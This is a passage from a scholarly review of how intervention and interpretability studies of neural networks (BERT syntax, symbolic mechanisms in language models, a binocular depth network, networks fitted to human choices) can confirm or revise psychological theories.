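Intervening on a trained network can't show whether it needed a structure in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) add in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure can develop early, stop being useful, and become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still harms performance. They compare such a structure to the human tailbone.

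BERT learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads draw information mainly from a word's syntactic neighbours, the words linked to it in the kind of dependency tree that structural probes recover. This pattern appears suddenly during training, and BERT's grammar improves abruptly soon afterwards. The order suggests that syntactic attention makes the improvement possible, but a third change could have caused both.

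To find out, Chen and colleagues changed what training rewarded:

total error = prediction error + λ × (attention between syntactic neighbours)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often a model rated the grammatical one as more probable. Guessing would score 50%. The averages over three runs, after 100,000 training steps, were:

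| Syntactic attention | Grammar score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 74% | 1.77 |
| Promoted throughout | 74% | 2.39 |
| Suppressed throughout | 67% | 2.02 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 1.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention lowered the model's score by 7 of the 24 points by which it normally beats guessing, so the model evidently learned much of the grammar in some other way. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The penalty also made it harder for the model to use a word's syntactic neighbours, which are often the most useful words for predicting it. Some of the drop may come from losing that information rather than from losing a syntactic structure. Penalising attention to equally informative words that aren't syntactic neighbours would help to distinguish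 these explanations.

The other two rows matter at least as much for a theory of language. Promoting syntactic attention made the model much worse at predicting words and no better at grammar. Suppressing it briefly made prediction slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns more easily if syntactic attention doesn't dominate right away. Suppressing syntactic attention for too long prevented its sudden rise altogether.

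### Swaps that create the effect they seem to find

A swap along a learned direction can change a network's answer even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed how two parts of a network can together cause this. Suppose one unit is 1 when two shapes match and −1 when they differ, but has no outgoing connections. A second unit is 0 for every ordinary input, but any positive value would push the output towards "same". The network gets its usual answers from other units.

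A display of different shapes then gives (−1, 0), and a display of matching shapes gives (1, 0). If a researcher swaps the two displays' activity along the direction halfway between the two units, (1, 1)/√2, the first display's activity becomes (0, 1). The second unit is now active, so the network answers "same". The swap used the difference in the first unit, which has no influence on the answer, to activate the second unit, which was 0 for both displays. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network represents sameness along this direction.

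Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a real model, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the positions, and confirmed it with experiments on the mechanism as well as the output. They consider the residual stream, where Boguraev and colleagues made their swaps, less prone to the illusion.

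*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and others, who argued that a swap isn't necessarily faulty just because it uses directions that don't affect the output. That seems fair for a direction that is mostly right but includes some irrelevant activity. The defence is weaker when the swap's effect depends on the irrelevant activity, as in the example with two units.

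Sutter and colleagues describe a related problem that can occur without an inactive unit. An English language model encodes whether a subject is a man or a woman, and it also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". If a swap joins the two, replacing "man" with "woman" can make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". It then looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, but English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one. Sutter and colleagues call this kind of false discovery a parasite feature. They found real cases in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

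Boguraev and Mahowald also co-wrote this work, which bears on their filler–gap study. That study is safer than the gender example because the model's ordinary predictions do depend on whether there is a filler. But a learned direction might connect information about the filler to the ending of the sentence at a point where the model itself doesn't connect them. The two controls wouldn't reveal this, because neither varies whether there is a filler. The study is therefore better evidence that the model represents fillers similarly across constructions than that it processes them at the places where the swaps worked.

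### Can any network implement any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search normally looks for directions, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Some networks don't, so a researcher might want to allow more complicated maps between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

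The proof works because a layer that loses no information still identifies the exact input. A sufficiently flexible map can recover that input, compute the algorithm's steps itself, and return whatever activity produces the required answer. The swaps then succeed because of the map. Similarly, a large probe can succeed by memorising its labels.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the task of comparing two pairs, such a network reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy, where chance is about 50%. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, untrained language models reached 100%.

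Linear maps gave more sensible results. On the sentences about names, they scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But their scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution. Tests with linear maps therefore also need a comparison with an untrained network.

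Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also cause one another to change as the program requires. This requirement does not rule out the maps in the new proof, since they preserve the effects of interventions.

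They still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement an algorithm, because a researcher can learn from it how to control the system. But they deny that every implementation explains the system's behaviour. For example, a circuit might compare two pairs by computing only whether the first pair match and what the final answer is. A map can recover from those two facts whether the second pair match: if the first pair match and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. On their account, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm, although it never compares the second pair separately. They allow that we may not want to explain its success by saying it represents that comparison.

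Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new cases. If a child uses the three-step algorithm on shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should succeed with arrows too. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. Sutter and colleagues' own results fit this criterion, since a flexible map had low accuracy when they tested it on names that weren't in its training data.

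Geiger and colleagues also point out that the maps in the proof are hard to learn. This is a weaker defence, because flexible maps failed on only one of the three algorithms in the experiments on comparing pairs.

Their reply is a larger concession than it may seem, because it means that the claim "the network implements the algorithm" doesn't settle how the network produces its behaviour, which is what a psychologist wants to know when asking whether it uses a construct. Several different algorithms may also pass the test for the same network. The claim becomes useful to psychology once the researcher has limited the map in advance, shown that the map fails on an untrained network, and used the algorithm to predict the network's answers to inputs unlike those used to find it.

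## Describing the solution in psychological terms

By intervening on a network, a researcher can learn how changing particular units affects its answer. Psychologists can't compare these findings with a theory of people, because people don't have those units. The researcher has to restate the findings as an account of what each part does for the task, in terms that could also be true of a person. For example, "Unit 14 has a negative connection to the output for 'near'" could be restated as "Some mismatches between the two eyes' images count as evidence against a near surface," which describes a process that human vision might share.

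Restating the map in psychological terms means leaving out details that matter only to that network, which usually include how many units do a job and where they are. If such a detail changes when the researcher retrains the network, but the answers and errors stay the same, the description can omit it. The description should keep the order of the steps and the information each step uses and loses, because these affect which mistakes the system makes. The researcher can then decide whether to keep, amend or drop each claim in the theory, since a theory may be right about what the mind works out but wrong about how.

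### The older theory of depth from two eyes

An object usually casts its image on slightly different places in the two eyes. This difference, called binocular disparity, depends on how far away the object is. According to *Stereopsis without correspondence*, scientists didn't realise that comparing the two views improves depth perception until 1838, when Charles Wheatstone described his stereoscope.

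The standard theory is that the brain finds the same feature in both images, measures its disparity and calculates the depth by geometry. The hard part is matching each spot in the left image to the correct spot in the right, which is called the correspondence problem. Many spots look alike, so there are many false matches. The usual solution is to slide one image across the other and choose the shift that makes them most similar.

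The disparity energy model explains how cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, might estimate depth from disparity. Simple cells respond to patterns of light and dark in the two eyes. A complex cell adds up the responses of simple cells that all prefer the same disparity, and the most active complex cell indicates the depth.

But many simple cells in V1 prefer different patterns in the two eyes, such as a bright spot in one and a dark spot in the other. A single object wouldn't normally produce that combination, so these cells seem useless to a system that looks for matches.

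### A network that learned to judge depth

In *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, Goncalves and Welchman (2017) trained a small network to classify surfaces as near or far. The network had two output units and 28 kinds of hidden unit, each with one filter for the left image and one for the right. After training on 32,300 pairs of image patches made from photographs, it classified 99.23% of new pairs correctly.

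Only 3 of the 28 kinds of unit detected the same pattern at different positions in the two images. Most of the others combined a difference in position with a difference in pattern, as many V1 cells do. Suppose one unit responds to a bright spot at position 2 in the left image, together with a dark spot at position 2 and a bright spot at position 3 in the right image. When this unit is active, the images probably match at a shift of one position and not at a shift of zero, so its activity is evidence for one depth and against another.

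The network's connections from hidden units to outputs largely followed this logic, and Goncalves and Welchman summarised it in a formula:

evidence for shift δ = r₁c₁(δ) + r₂c₂(δ) + … + rₙcₙ(δ)

Here r is a unit's activity, and c(δ) measures how well its two filters match when one is shifted by δ. It is calculated by multiplying the shifted filters point by point and adding the products. For the unit in the example, c(1) is 1 × 1 = 1 and c(0) is 1 × (−1) = −1. In the trained network, the connection weights had a correlation of 0.89 with the values of c(δ). Goncalves and Welchman use the term "proscription" for treating mismatches as evidence against a depth.

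They also removed the seven kinds of unit whose patterns were most alike in the two eyes. Accuracy stayed at 99.97%, whereas removing seven kinds at random usually lowered it considerably. The network could therefore perform the task without its best detectors of true matches. The remaining units still supplied evidence for the right depth as well as against the wrong ones, so the network didn't work by suppression alone.

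### What proscription explained

Vision scientists often use random-dot patterns, in which the only cue to depth is that some dots have shifted between the two eyes. In an anticorrelated pattern, every dot that is bright in one eye is dark in the other. The disparity that normally excites a V1 complex cell now suppresses it, but by a smaller amount. The energy model predicts this reversal but not the weaker response, so theorists had added processing stages to it.

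The network did both without an extra stage. Although it had trained only on photographs, it judged ordinary random-dot patterns correctly 99.93% of the time. It judged anticorrelated ones correctly only 8.83% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose that, for an ordinary pattern, the units in favour of "near" add 10 to that output and the units against it subtract 4, leaving 6. Goncalves and Welchman found that anticorrelated dots hardly changed the activity of the units in favour but greatly increased that of the units against. If the units against now subtract 13, the result is −3, which is opposite in sign and smaller in magnitude.

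Proscription also helps explain why people judge depth better in a pattern that mixes dark and bright dots than in one with dots of a single shade. The older theory has trouble explaining this advantage because the mixture hardly affects the similarity between the two images at the correct shift. At a wrong shift, however, a mixed pattern pairs many dark dots with bright ones, and these mismatches are evidence against that shift. The network showed an advantage close to the published human one.

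A near object hides part of the background from one eye but not the other. People use these regions to see depth, even though the regions have no match in the other eye's image. At the edges of such regions, the network gave the same order of depth that people report. It gave no clear depth for a repeating striped pattern that people can see as either near or far. When a change of background led people to favour one interpretation, the network favoured it too. Goncalves and Welchman say that the network provides signals on which these percepts could depend, but doesn't reproduce the percepts themselves.

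Comparing the network with the older theory claim by claim gives a mixed verdict:

| Claim of the older theory | What the network did | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Depth comes from the shift between the two images | Each output unit responded best to an edge shifted sideways between the eyes | Keep |
| Early cells look for the same feature in both eyes | Most hidden units preferred different patterns, and the network did well without the most similar ones | Drop |
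| A complex cell pools simple cells that prefer its own disparity | Each output unit pooled units with many preferences, some of them through negative connections | Amend |
| False matches are noise for the brain to discard | Mismatches counted as evidence against a depth | Amend |

The network is therefore an informative implementation of the older theory. It is also evidence against a proposal by Jenny Read and Bruce Cumming, in which cells that respond to different patterns in the two eyes help choose between candidate matches found by other cells. The network still judged depth well after losing the units that would have found those candidates.

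The energy model can also be repaired without the network. People can see depth in patterns where half the dots are anticorrelated, although the energy model gives no signal for them, and some researchers concluded that the brain must have a second process for matching. Henriksen, Cumming and Read (2016), in *A Single Mechanism Can Account for Human Perception of Depth*, showed that a simple change to the energy model's output is enough to explain this ability. Goncalves and Welchman also explain it with a single mechanism, so it doesn't favour either account. The case for proscription is that the same few steps explain a range of findings.

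Some features of the network don't belong in a theory of human vision. For example, all its filters were vertical, while different V1 cells prefer different orientations. Goncalves and Welchman suggest this is because the network had only one task, whereas V1 has to support many.

### How a language model completes a pattern

Vision scientists already had a mathematical model to compare with the depth network. Theories of abstract thought are vaguer, so the same finding can seem to support several of them. One example is a pattern task that Gary Marcus and colleagues gave to seven-month-old infants in 1999. Each sequence has three items and follows either the rule ABA, in which the last item repeats the first, or ABB, in which it repeats the second. The test items are new, so remembering particular items doesn't help. Researchers have used success on such tasks to argue that people have symbols,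 including variables that can stand for any item.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this task to 13 open language models from four families. Each prompt contained two complete examples made of arbitrary tokens and a third without its last item. Llama-3.1 70B, the model they studied most closely, was right 95% of the time.

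They proposed that the model works in three stages:

1. It compares the last item of each complete example with the earlier two and marks it as A or B, depending on which one it repeats.
2. It uses the marks in the complete examples to predict the mark of the missing item.
3. It finds the item with that mark in the unfinished example and gives it as the answer.

To test the first two stages, they chose pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer, and copied activity from one to the other:

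| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA, with marks from the ABB prompt | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ixe |

If the copied activity represented the token "ks", the answer would stay the same. If it represented the mark B, the model should now favour "ixe", which isn't the answer to either original prompt. Copying early-layer activity at the last items of the complete examples made the model favour "ixe". Copying middle-layer activity at the end of the prompt did the same, as expected if the model marks the examples before it predicts the missing mark.

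For the third stage, they used two prompts that had the same rule but swapped the two items of the unfinished example. Copying activity in later layers from the end of one prompt to the end of the other now shifted the model's preference between the items. All these tests measured how far the preference moved, so a score could be significant even if the model's answer stayed the same.

When Yang and colleagues switched off the attention heads with the highest scores for any one stage, the probability of the right answer soon fell to nearly zero. With low-scoring or random heads, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same result. Among the 12 other models, those in three families did the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had heads for all three stages. The older GPT-2 models did poorly, and the researchers found no robust sign of the first stage in them.

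The same three stages appeared in letter-string analogies and in analogies between words. But the heads that mattered for word analogies often differed from those that mattered for the other tasks. A description in terms of particular heads would therefore miss what the tasks have in common.

### Does the mechanism confirm symbols?

Yang and colleagues argue that the model's solution is largely a form of symbol processing. The marks work for any items, and the model uses them as pointers to items stored elsewhere. These are two central properties of variables in a symbolic system. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that networks can acquire abstract reasoning by developing their own form of symbol processing. In the extended version, they make the stronger claim that networks can do so "only" in this way.

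Later work by one of the same researchers gives some reason to doubt the word "only". Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They calculated the average difference in activity between the two rules at the last item of the example, then used it to try to switch the rule in new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

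When the training sequences used at least 500 different tokens, the flip rate was close to 100%. With 100 tokens it was 5%, even though the networks had learned the task and could apply it to new sequences of those tokens. Training with ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95%, and training the original networks for much longer also raised it sharply. Li and Webb infer that these networks first found a solution based on token statistics and only later a symbolic one.

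Some tokens can also reveal the answer. When every token always had the same role in training, either A or B, the flip rate fell to almost zero. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, these networks failed if they had a small vocabulary but still succeeded if they had a large one. The variety of the training data therefore affected how far the solution generalised.

Li and Webb also removed features of the architecture that might have favoured symbols. Even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. This counts against the view that networks need built-in symbolic machinery to learn such rules. However, the flip rate is a fairly weak test for symbols because there are only two rules, so a network could pass with a single yes-or-no signal for "the last item repeats the second". Such a signal is abstract, because it doesn't depend on the items, but it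 needn't be a variable that points to one of them.

The networks that Li and Webb studied in detail reproduced only the first of the three stages. They then gradually transformed their representation of the two items in the unfinished example, in a way that depended on the rule, until the right one was in position for output. This process replaced the separate steps of predicting a mark and retrieving an item. A psychologist therefore can't infer from a person's success on the task which of these procedures the person used.

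### Revising the idea of a variable

The match with a classical symbolic system is also imperfect in the large model. The outputs of the first two stages mostly reflect the marks A and B but retain some information about the tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues say the model probably implements only an approximate form of the symbolic procedure. They suggest this might explain content effects, in which both people and language models reason differently about different content.

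If the suggestion is right, psychologists could revise the idea of a variable to something like Millière's "fuzzy" version. But the leftover information may have no effect. Yang and colleagues' decoder identified the rule from the activity of these heads with over 98% accuracy on tokens it hadn't seen, so part of the activity is almost perfectly abstract. If later stages use only that part, the leftover information can't cause content effects. Swapping only the leftover part would help show whether it has an effect.

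A plainer description of the three stages is that the model notes which position the last item repeats, expects the same repetition in the next example, and copies the item from that position. Yang and colleagues' results partly support this description. In a variant with four-item rules, the second-stage heads found the relevant part of an example mainly by its position. For these simple rules, "A" and "the first position" refer to the same thing.

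The plainer description doesn't eliminate variables, because a position that can hold any item and lets the model retrieve it functions much like a variable. But it does make the finding more modest. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' language of thought also includes predicates, logical operators and representations that can be used freely in inference, and this task tests none of those. The results support keeping the idea of variables but allowing them to be approximate, and withholding judgement on the rest of the language of thought.

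### Symbols as a description of the problem

One way to keep symbolic theories is to move them to a more abstract level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) proposes this after reviewing three abilities that researchers have taken as evidence for symbols in the mind: combining familiar parts in new ways, producing an open-ended range of new thoughts and sentences, and learning rules from a few examples. Modern networks do all three to a considerable degree. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that doesn't appear in its training data.

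Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence that people think by manipulating symbols, a claim at Marr's algorithmic level. They still expect symbolic systems to be useful at the computational level, as descriptions of the problem that people and networks solve. They point out that the successful networks were all trained on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

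They add that people often depart from ideal symbolic behaviour. In some tasks that involve combining rules, people use shortcuts, and networks trained on many small learning problems predict the variety of people's responses better than purely symbolic models do. However, Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that large language models need far more text than people do.

Griffiths and colleagues' argument removes some of the support for symbols at the algorithmic level, but it doesn't show that people lack them. They allow that networks might succeed by implementing symbolic systems, and say that understanding how networks do this could provide new support for symbols. They cite Yang and colleagues' work as a possible example. Webb is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible.

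Moving symbols to the computational level, however, leaves psychologists with a theory that doesn't specify any steps. On its own, such a theory can't explain why some inferences take longer or produce more errors. Anyone who wanted symbols to explain those facts would have to give up that explanation or find new evidence for it.

### Fillers and roles

A filler–role theory describes the steps without first deciding whether the network has symbols in the classical sense. In the unfinished example "ks ixe", "ks" fills role A and "ixe" fills role B. Such a theory has to explain how the system keeps track of which item fills which role.

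Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds the vector for a role to the vector for the item. This works because a language model has a separate vector for each position in the text. If a system had to store the whole example in a single vector, addition would fail because the sum ks + A + ixe + B would be the same whether "ks" had role A or role B. The tensor product, which Zhang and McCoy use, avoids this problem.

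The two schemes correspond to different ideas about memory, in which people hold items either in separate slots or in one combined pattern. Psychologists could start from that difference when revising a theory of working memory. The word "symbol" is too general to distinguish the two.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the filler–role formula predicts the effects of interventions. They gave language models a sentence such as "the actor will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the". Copying activity from a sentence about a linguist can make the model complete the second sentence with "linguist" instead of "actor". They also used their formula to calculate how the activity should differ between the actor and linguist sentences, and changed the activity by that amount instead of copying it. The effects of the two methods had a correlation above 0.999 across all layers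 and word positions in each of three models.

This is good evidence that the models use something like the structure in the formula, though the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes many positions where agreement is easy, since neither kind of swap should have much effect. Because Zhang and McCoy chose the roles in advance, the experiment also couldn't reveal that a model divides sentences in some other way.

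### Finding only what one can name

In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim raised the more general worry that researchers may find in a network only what they already have words for. Barez and colleagues list a related question, how interpretation relates to truth, among the open problems of interpretability.

The work on symbols shows why the worry is reasonable. Yang and colleagues took their first stage from an existing architecture designed for abstract relations, then tested whether a language model does something similar. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* starts even more firmly from symbols, developing a language for writing symbolic programs, based on a classical architecture from cognitive science, to investigate how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could process symbols. Such work can establish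 that a symbolic solution is possible, but researchers who look only for that solution won't learn whether training produced a different one.

Researchers can also describe the same results in terms that make different psychological claims. Melissa Wessel traced the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples in the prompt increased. Copying activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% when the model had seen only one example. Two versions of this work report the same accuracy figures under different titles, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*. "Symbolic" and "compositional" mean different things to a psychologist, since a system can combine parts in a regular way without having variables that point to them.

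Researchers can find solutions they didn't expect if they use methods that don't depend on a named construct. Li and Webb followed the main directions of variation in their network's activity from layer to layer, which helped them find the transformation that replaced the second and third stages. Goncalves and Welchman read the depth network's weights and found a rule that had no good term in the language of feature detection. They could define the rule by a formula before they named it proscription. Other vision scientists can therefore test it by the responses the formula predicts, even if they would have named it differently.

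## Extracting theories from networks fitted to human choices

Unlike the depth network, a network fitted to human behaviour resembles people by design. Researchers can still use it to estimate how predictable people's choices are and to find predictable choices that the current theory gets wrong.

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two gambles, and nothing we know about them distinguishes them from the other 30%. Then nobody can predict more than 70% of the choices correctly. Psychologists call this limit the noise ceiling. A theory that gets 68% right is nearly as good as it can be, though 68% would be a poor result if the ceiling were 95%.

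A large network can detect almost any pattern in human choices if it has enough data, so its accuracy is an estimate of how well those choices can be predicted. The estimate may be too low, because a better network might find patterns that this one missed. If a theory and the network are both tested on choices the network wasn't trained on, the theory therefore misses at least as much predictable behaviour as the gap between their accuracies.

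### Comparing a theory's errors with a network's

In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths introduced scientific regret minimisation, which compares a theory with a network's predictions instead of with the raw choices. Suppose a theory assigned a 5% probability to the move a player made. The theory may be wrong, or the player may have slipped. If a network trained on millions of moves also assigned the move 5%, a slip is the more likely explanation. If the network assigned it 60%, people probably make such moves regularly, for a reason the theory leaves out.

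In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) applied this method to four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to line up four. They had 10,874,547 games that 1.2 million users of a phone app had played against a computer. But most positions after the opening occurred only once, so the researchers couldn't simply count what people do in each one.

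They started with a planning model that earlier experiments had refined. The model scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It discards moves with low scores, then searches further along the most promising line of play. It makes human-like mistakes because it includes random noise and sometimes fails to detect a feature.

The researchers trained 25 networks of increasing size to predict the next move from the board alone, until larger networks did little better. On games kept out of training, the largest network correctly predicted 41.7% of moves and the planning model 34.9%. The network typically gave the actual move a probability of about 15%, and the planning model about 11% (the average −ln(probability) was 1.87 for the network and 2.17 for the model).

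To find the positions responsible for the gap, Kuperwajs and colleagues calculated how far the two sets of predictions diverged:

D = Σ N(m) · ln(N(m) / T(m))

N(m) is the network's probability for move m, T(m) is the planning model's, and the sum runs over all possible moves. If the network gives a blocking move 0.8 and everything else 0.2, while the model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.36. If the two agree completely, D is zero. The researchers then looked for common features among the positions with the largest D.

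The researchers noticed that many users open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding this bias to the model improved its predictions slightly. The model also often ignored an immediate threat from the opponent. A blocking move may create no promising pattern of its own, so the model scored it low and discarded it before looking ahead. Giving immediate threats their own weight fixed this. The fault would have been hard to find by examining the scoring rule or the search alone, because it came from how they interacted.

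The third idea came from positions in which users seemed to build or block rows of three that had no room for a fourth piece. Adding these "phantom features" corrected the predictions for those positions but did not improve predictions overall, so the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that people use such features.

The first two changes together closed about a tenth of the gap, 0.03 out of 0.30. The improvement held for 543,727 games that the researchers had kept for testing. However, these games came from the same app, where the computer opponent used a version of the planning model, so some of the users' habits may be specific to that opponent. The ceiling also applies only to predicting an unidentified player, and a network given the player's identity might do better.

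Comparing errors is the least direct way to get a theory from a network. It identifies the positions where the existing theory is missing something, but a person still has to work out what is missing.

### Building part of a theory into the network

Peterson and colleagues got more of the theory from the network itself in 2021 by restricting what it could learn. They collected people's choices on more than 13,000 problems, each a choice between two gambles, in a dataset called choices13k. They then trained a series of networks, starting with ones that had to follow the form of a classical theory:

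value of a gamble = π(p₁)u(x₁) + π(p₂)u(x₂) + …

Each x is a possible payoff and p is its probability. The function u gives the payoff's subjective value, and π gives the weight a person attaches to its probability. The theorist supplies the equation, and the network learns the shapes of u and π, which researchers can then plot.

For example, suppose the learned curves assign a value of 60 to $100, a value of 32 to $45, and a weight of 0.45 to a probability of 50%. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth 0.45 × 60 = 27, less than the 32 for a certain $45. The network therefore predicts that people will take the certain $45, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

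Relaxing the network's restrictions one at a time shows which of the theory's assumptions are wrong. If predictions improve when a payoff's value can depend on the other gamble, people probably don't evaluate each gamble separately. Oh and Gobet report that Peterson and colleagues recovered the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between risks, and also found context effects that all 21 existing theories had missed.

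The unrestricted network predicted best but was the hardest to interpret. Peterson and colleagues therefore proposed a more interpretable model, which Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) describe in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. If one gamble is clearly better, the model predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it. Otherwise, it combines two classical models in proportions that depend on the gambles. It keeps the classical theory's subjective values and probability weights but allows people to have more than one version of each.

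### A theory of choice or of one dataset?

Thomas and colleagues tested whether what networks learned from choices13k also applied to other people. They compared choices13k, which came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a dataset from laboratory experiments in which 446 participants at two Israeli institutions chose between gambles in 150 problems.

They trained one network on each dataset, after first training the laboratory network on simulated choices from an existing psychological model because the laboratory dataset was so small. The errors below are for problems that the researchers kept out of training. They are the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble, multiplied by 100:

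| Network | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |

An error of 0.53 means predictions typically miss by about 7 percentage points, and an error of 2.77 means about 17. Each network did much better on the kind of data it was trained on. The online network had learned from nearly a hundred times as many problems, so a lack of training data can't explain its failure on the laboratory data.

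The largest differences were in problems where one gamble was much better than the other. In the clearest cases, one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some payoff. For example, a 60% chance of $10 dominates a 50% chance of $10. The share of people choosing the dominating gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

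This suggested that the online participants' choices were noisier. Thomas and colleagues therefore took the laboratory network's prediction p and added two kinds of noise:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = 0.62 × ln(p / (1 − p))

final prediction = 0.72 × q + 0.28 × 0.5

The first line weakens every preference, and the second assumes that 28% of participants guess. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, q is about 86% and the final prediction is about 76%. This adjustment closed most of the gap on the online problems (last row of the table). Some improvement was expected because the researchers fitted the two noise settings to online choices, but two numbers can't capture much detail about 13,000 problems.

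Part of what networks learned from choices13k was therefore how noisy its participants were. This is a serious problem for Peterson and colleagues' fixed prediction about clearly better gambles, which probably underestimates how often laboratory participants choose them. It matters less for their claims about value curves and context. Neither kind of noise can move a prediction across 50%, so neither can explain why the gamble most people prefer changes with context.

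The re-analysis doesn't settle whether those claims hold in the laboratory. Thomas and colleagues tested unrestricted networks, not the readable theory, and they included kinds of problem Peterson and colleagues had left out. They also acknowledge that laboratory behaviour may not be the right standard, since laboratory participants often fail checks that they are following instructions. Peterson and colleagues had repeated their test on people from a second online service, but the laboratory data are a harder test because the setting also changed.

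The re-analysis depended on existing theory. The payoffs and probabilities of the gambles explained only 12% of the variation in how the two networks differed. Adding features that psychologists and economists had proposed, such as dominance, raised this to 58%. A popular automatic method for explaining networks did not straightforwardly recover those features.

### Shrinking the network

A network with only one or two hidden units can store very little about the past, so a researcher can plot everything it does. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted such networks to individual animals and people learning from rewards. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. At some point the probabilities switched without warning.

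The standard theory is that the monkey keeps a value for each option and updates it after every choice:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1, a value of 0.5 rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, and a value of 0.9 rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02. If we plot the change against the old value, the fixed rule always gives a straight line. A fitted network could give something different, as in this invented example:

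| Old value | Change under the fixed rule | Change in the network | Learning rate the network's change implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The network's changes form a curve, which suggests that the learning rate falls as the value rises instead of staying constant. This animal would therefore learn more from a reward it had little reason to expect.

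Ji-An and colleagues made this kind of plot from the networks' output, using the log odds of choosing one option over the other in place of a value. The fixed rule still gives a straight line on that scale, but a one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices gave curves, which the researchers interpret as a learning rate that depends on the monkey's current preference. The plots also supported the standard theory over a rival in which the monkey infers which option is currently better. The rival theory treats an unrewarded choice as being as informative as a reward for the other option, whereas in the network an unrewarded choice only weakened the preference.

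Similar networks fitted to simulated learners recovered the rules that had generated the data, which is evidence against the curve being an artefact of the kind of network. However, two-unit networks predicted the monkeys' choices best, so the changing learning rate may partly reflect a second quantity that a one-unit network cannot store.

The two-unit network led to a more specific revision. When a choice went unrewarded, its value didn't fall towards zero but moved towards the value of the other option:

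new value of chosen option = old value + c × (value of other option − old value)

Suppose c is 0.25, the chosen option has a value of 0.3 and the other has a value of 0.7. After a choice with no reward, the chosen option's value rises to 0.4. If it had moved towards zero at the same rate, it would have fallen to 0.225. The two rules therefore make opposite predictions about how an option's value changes when an animal tries the option it likes less and gets no reward.

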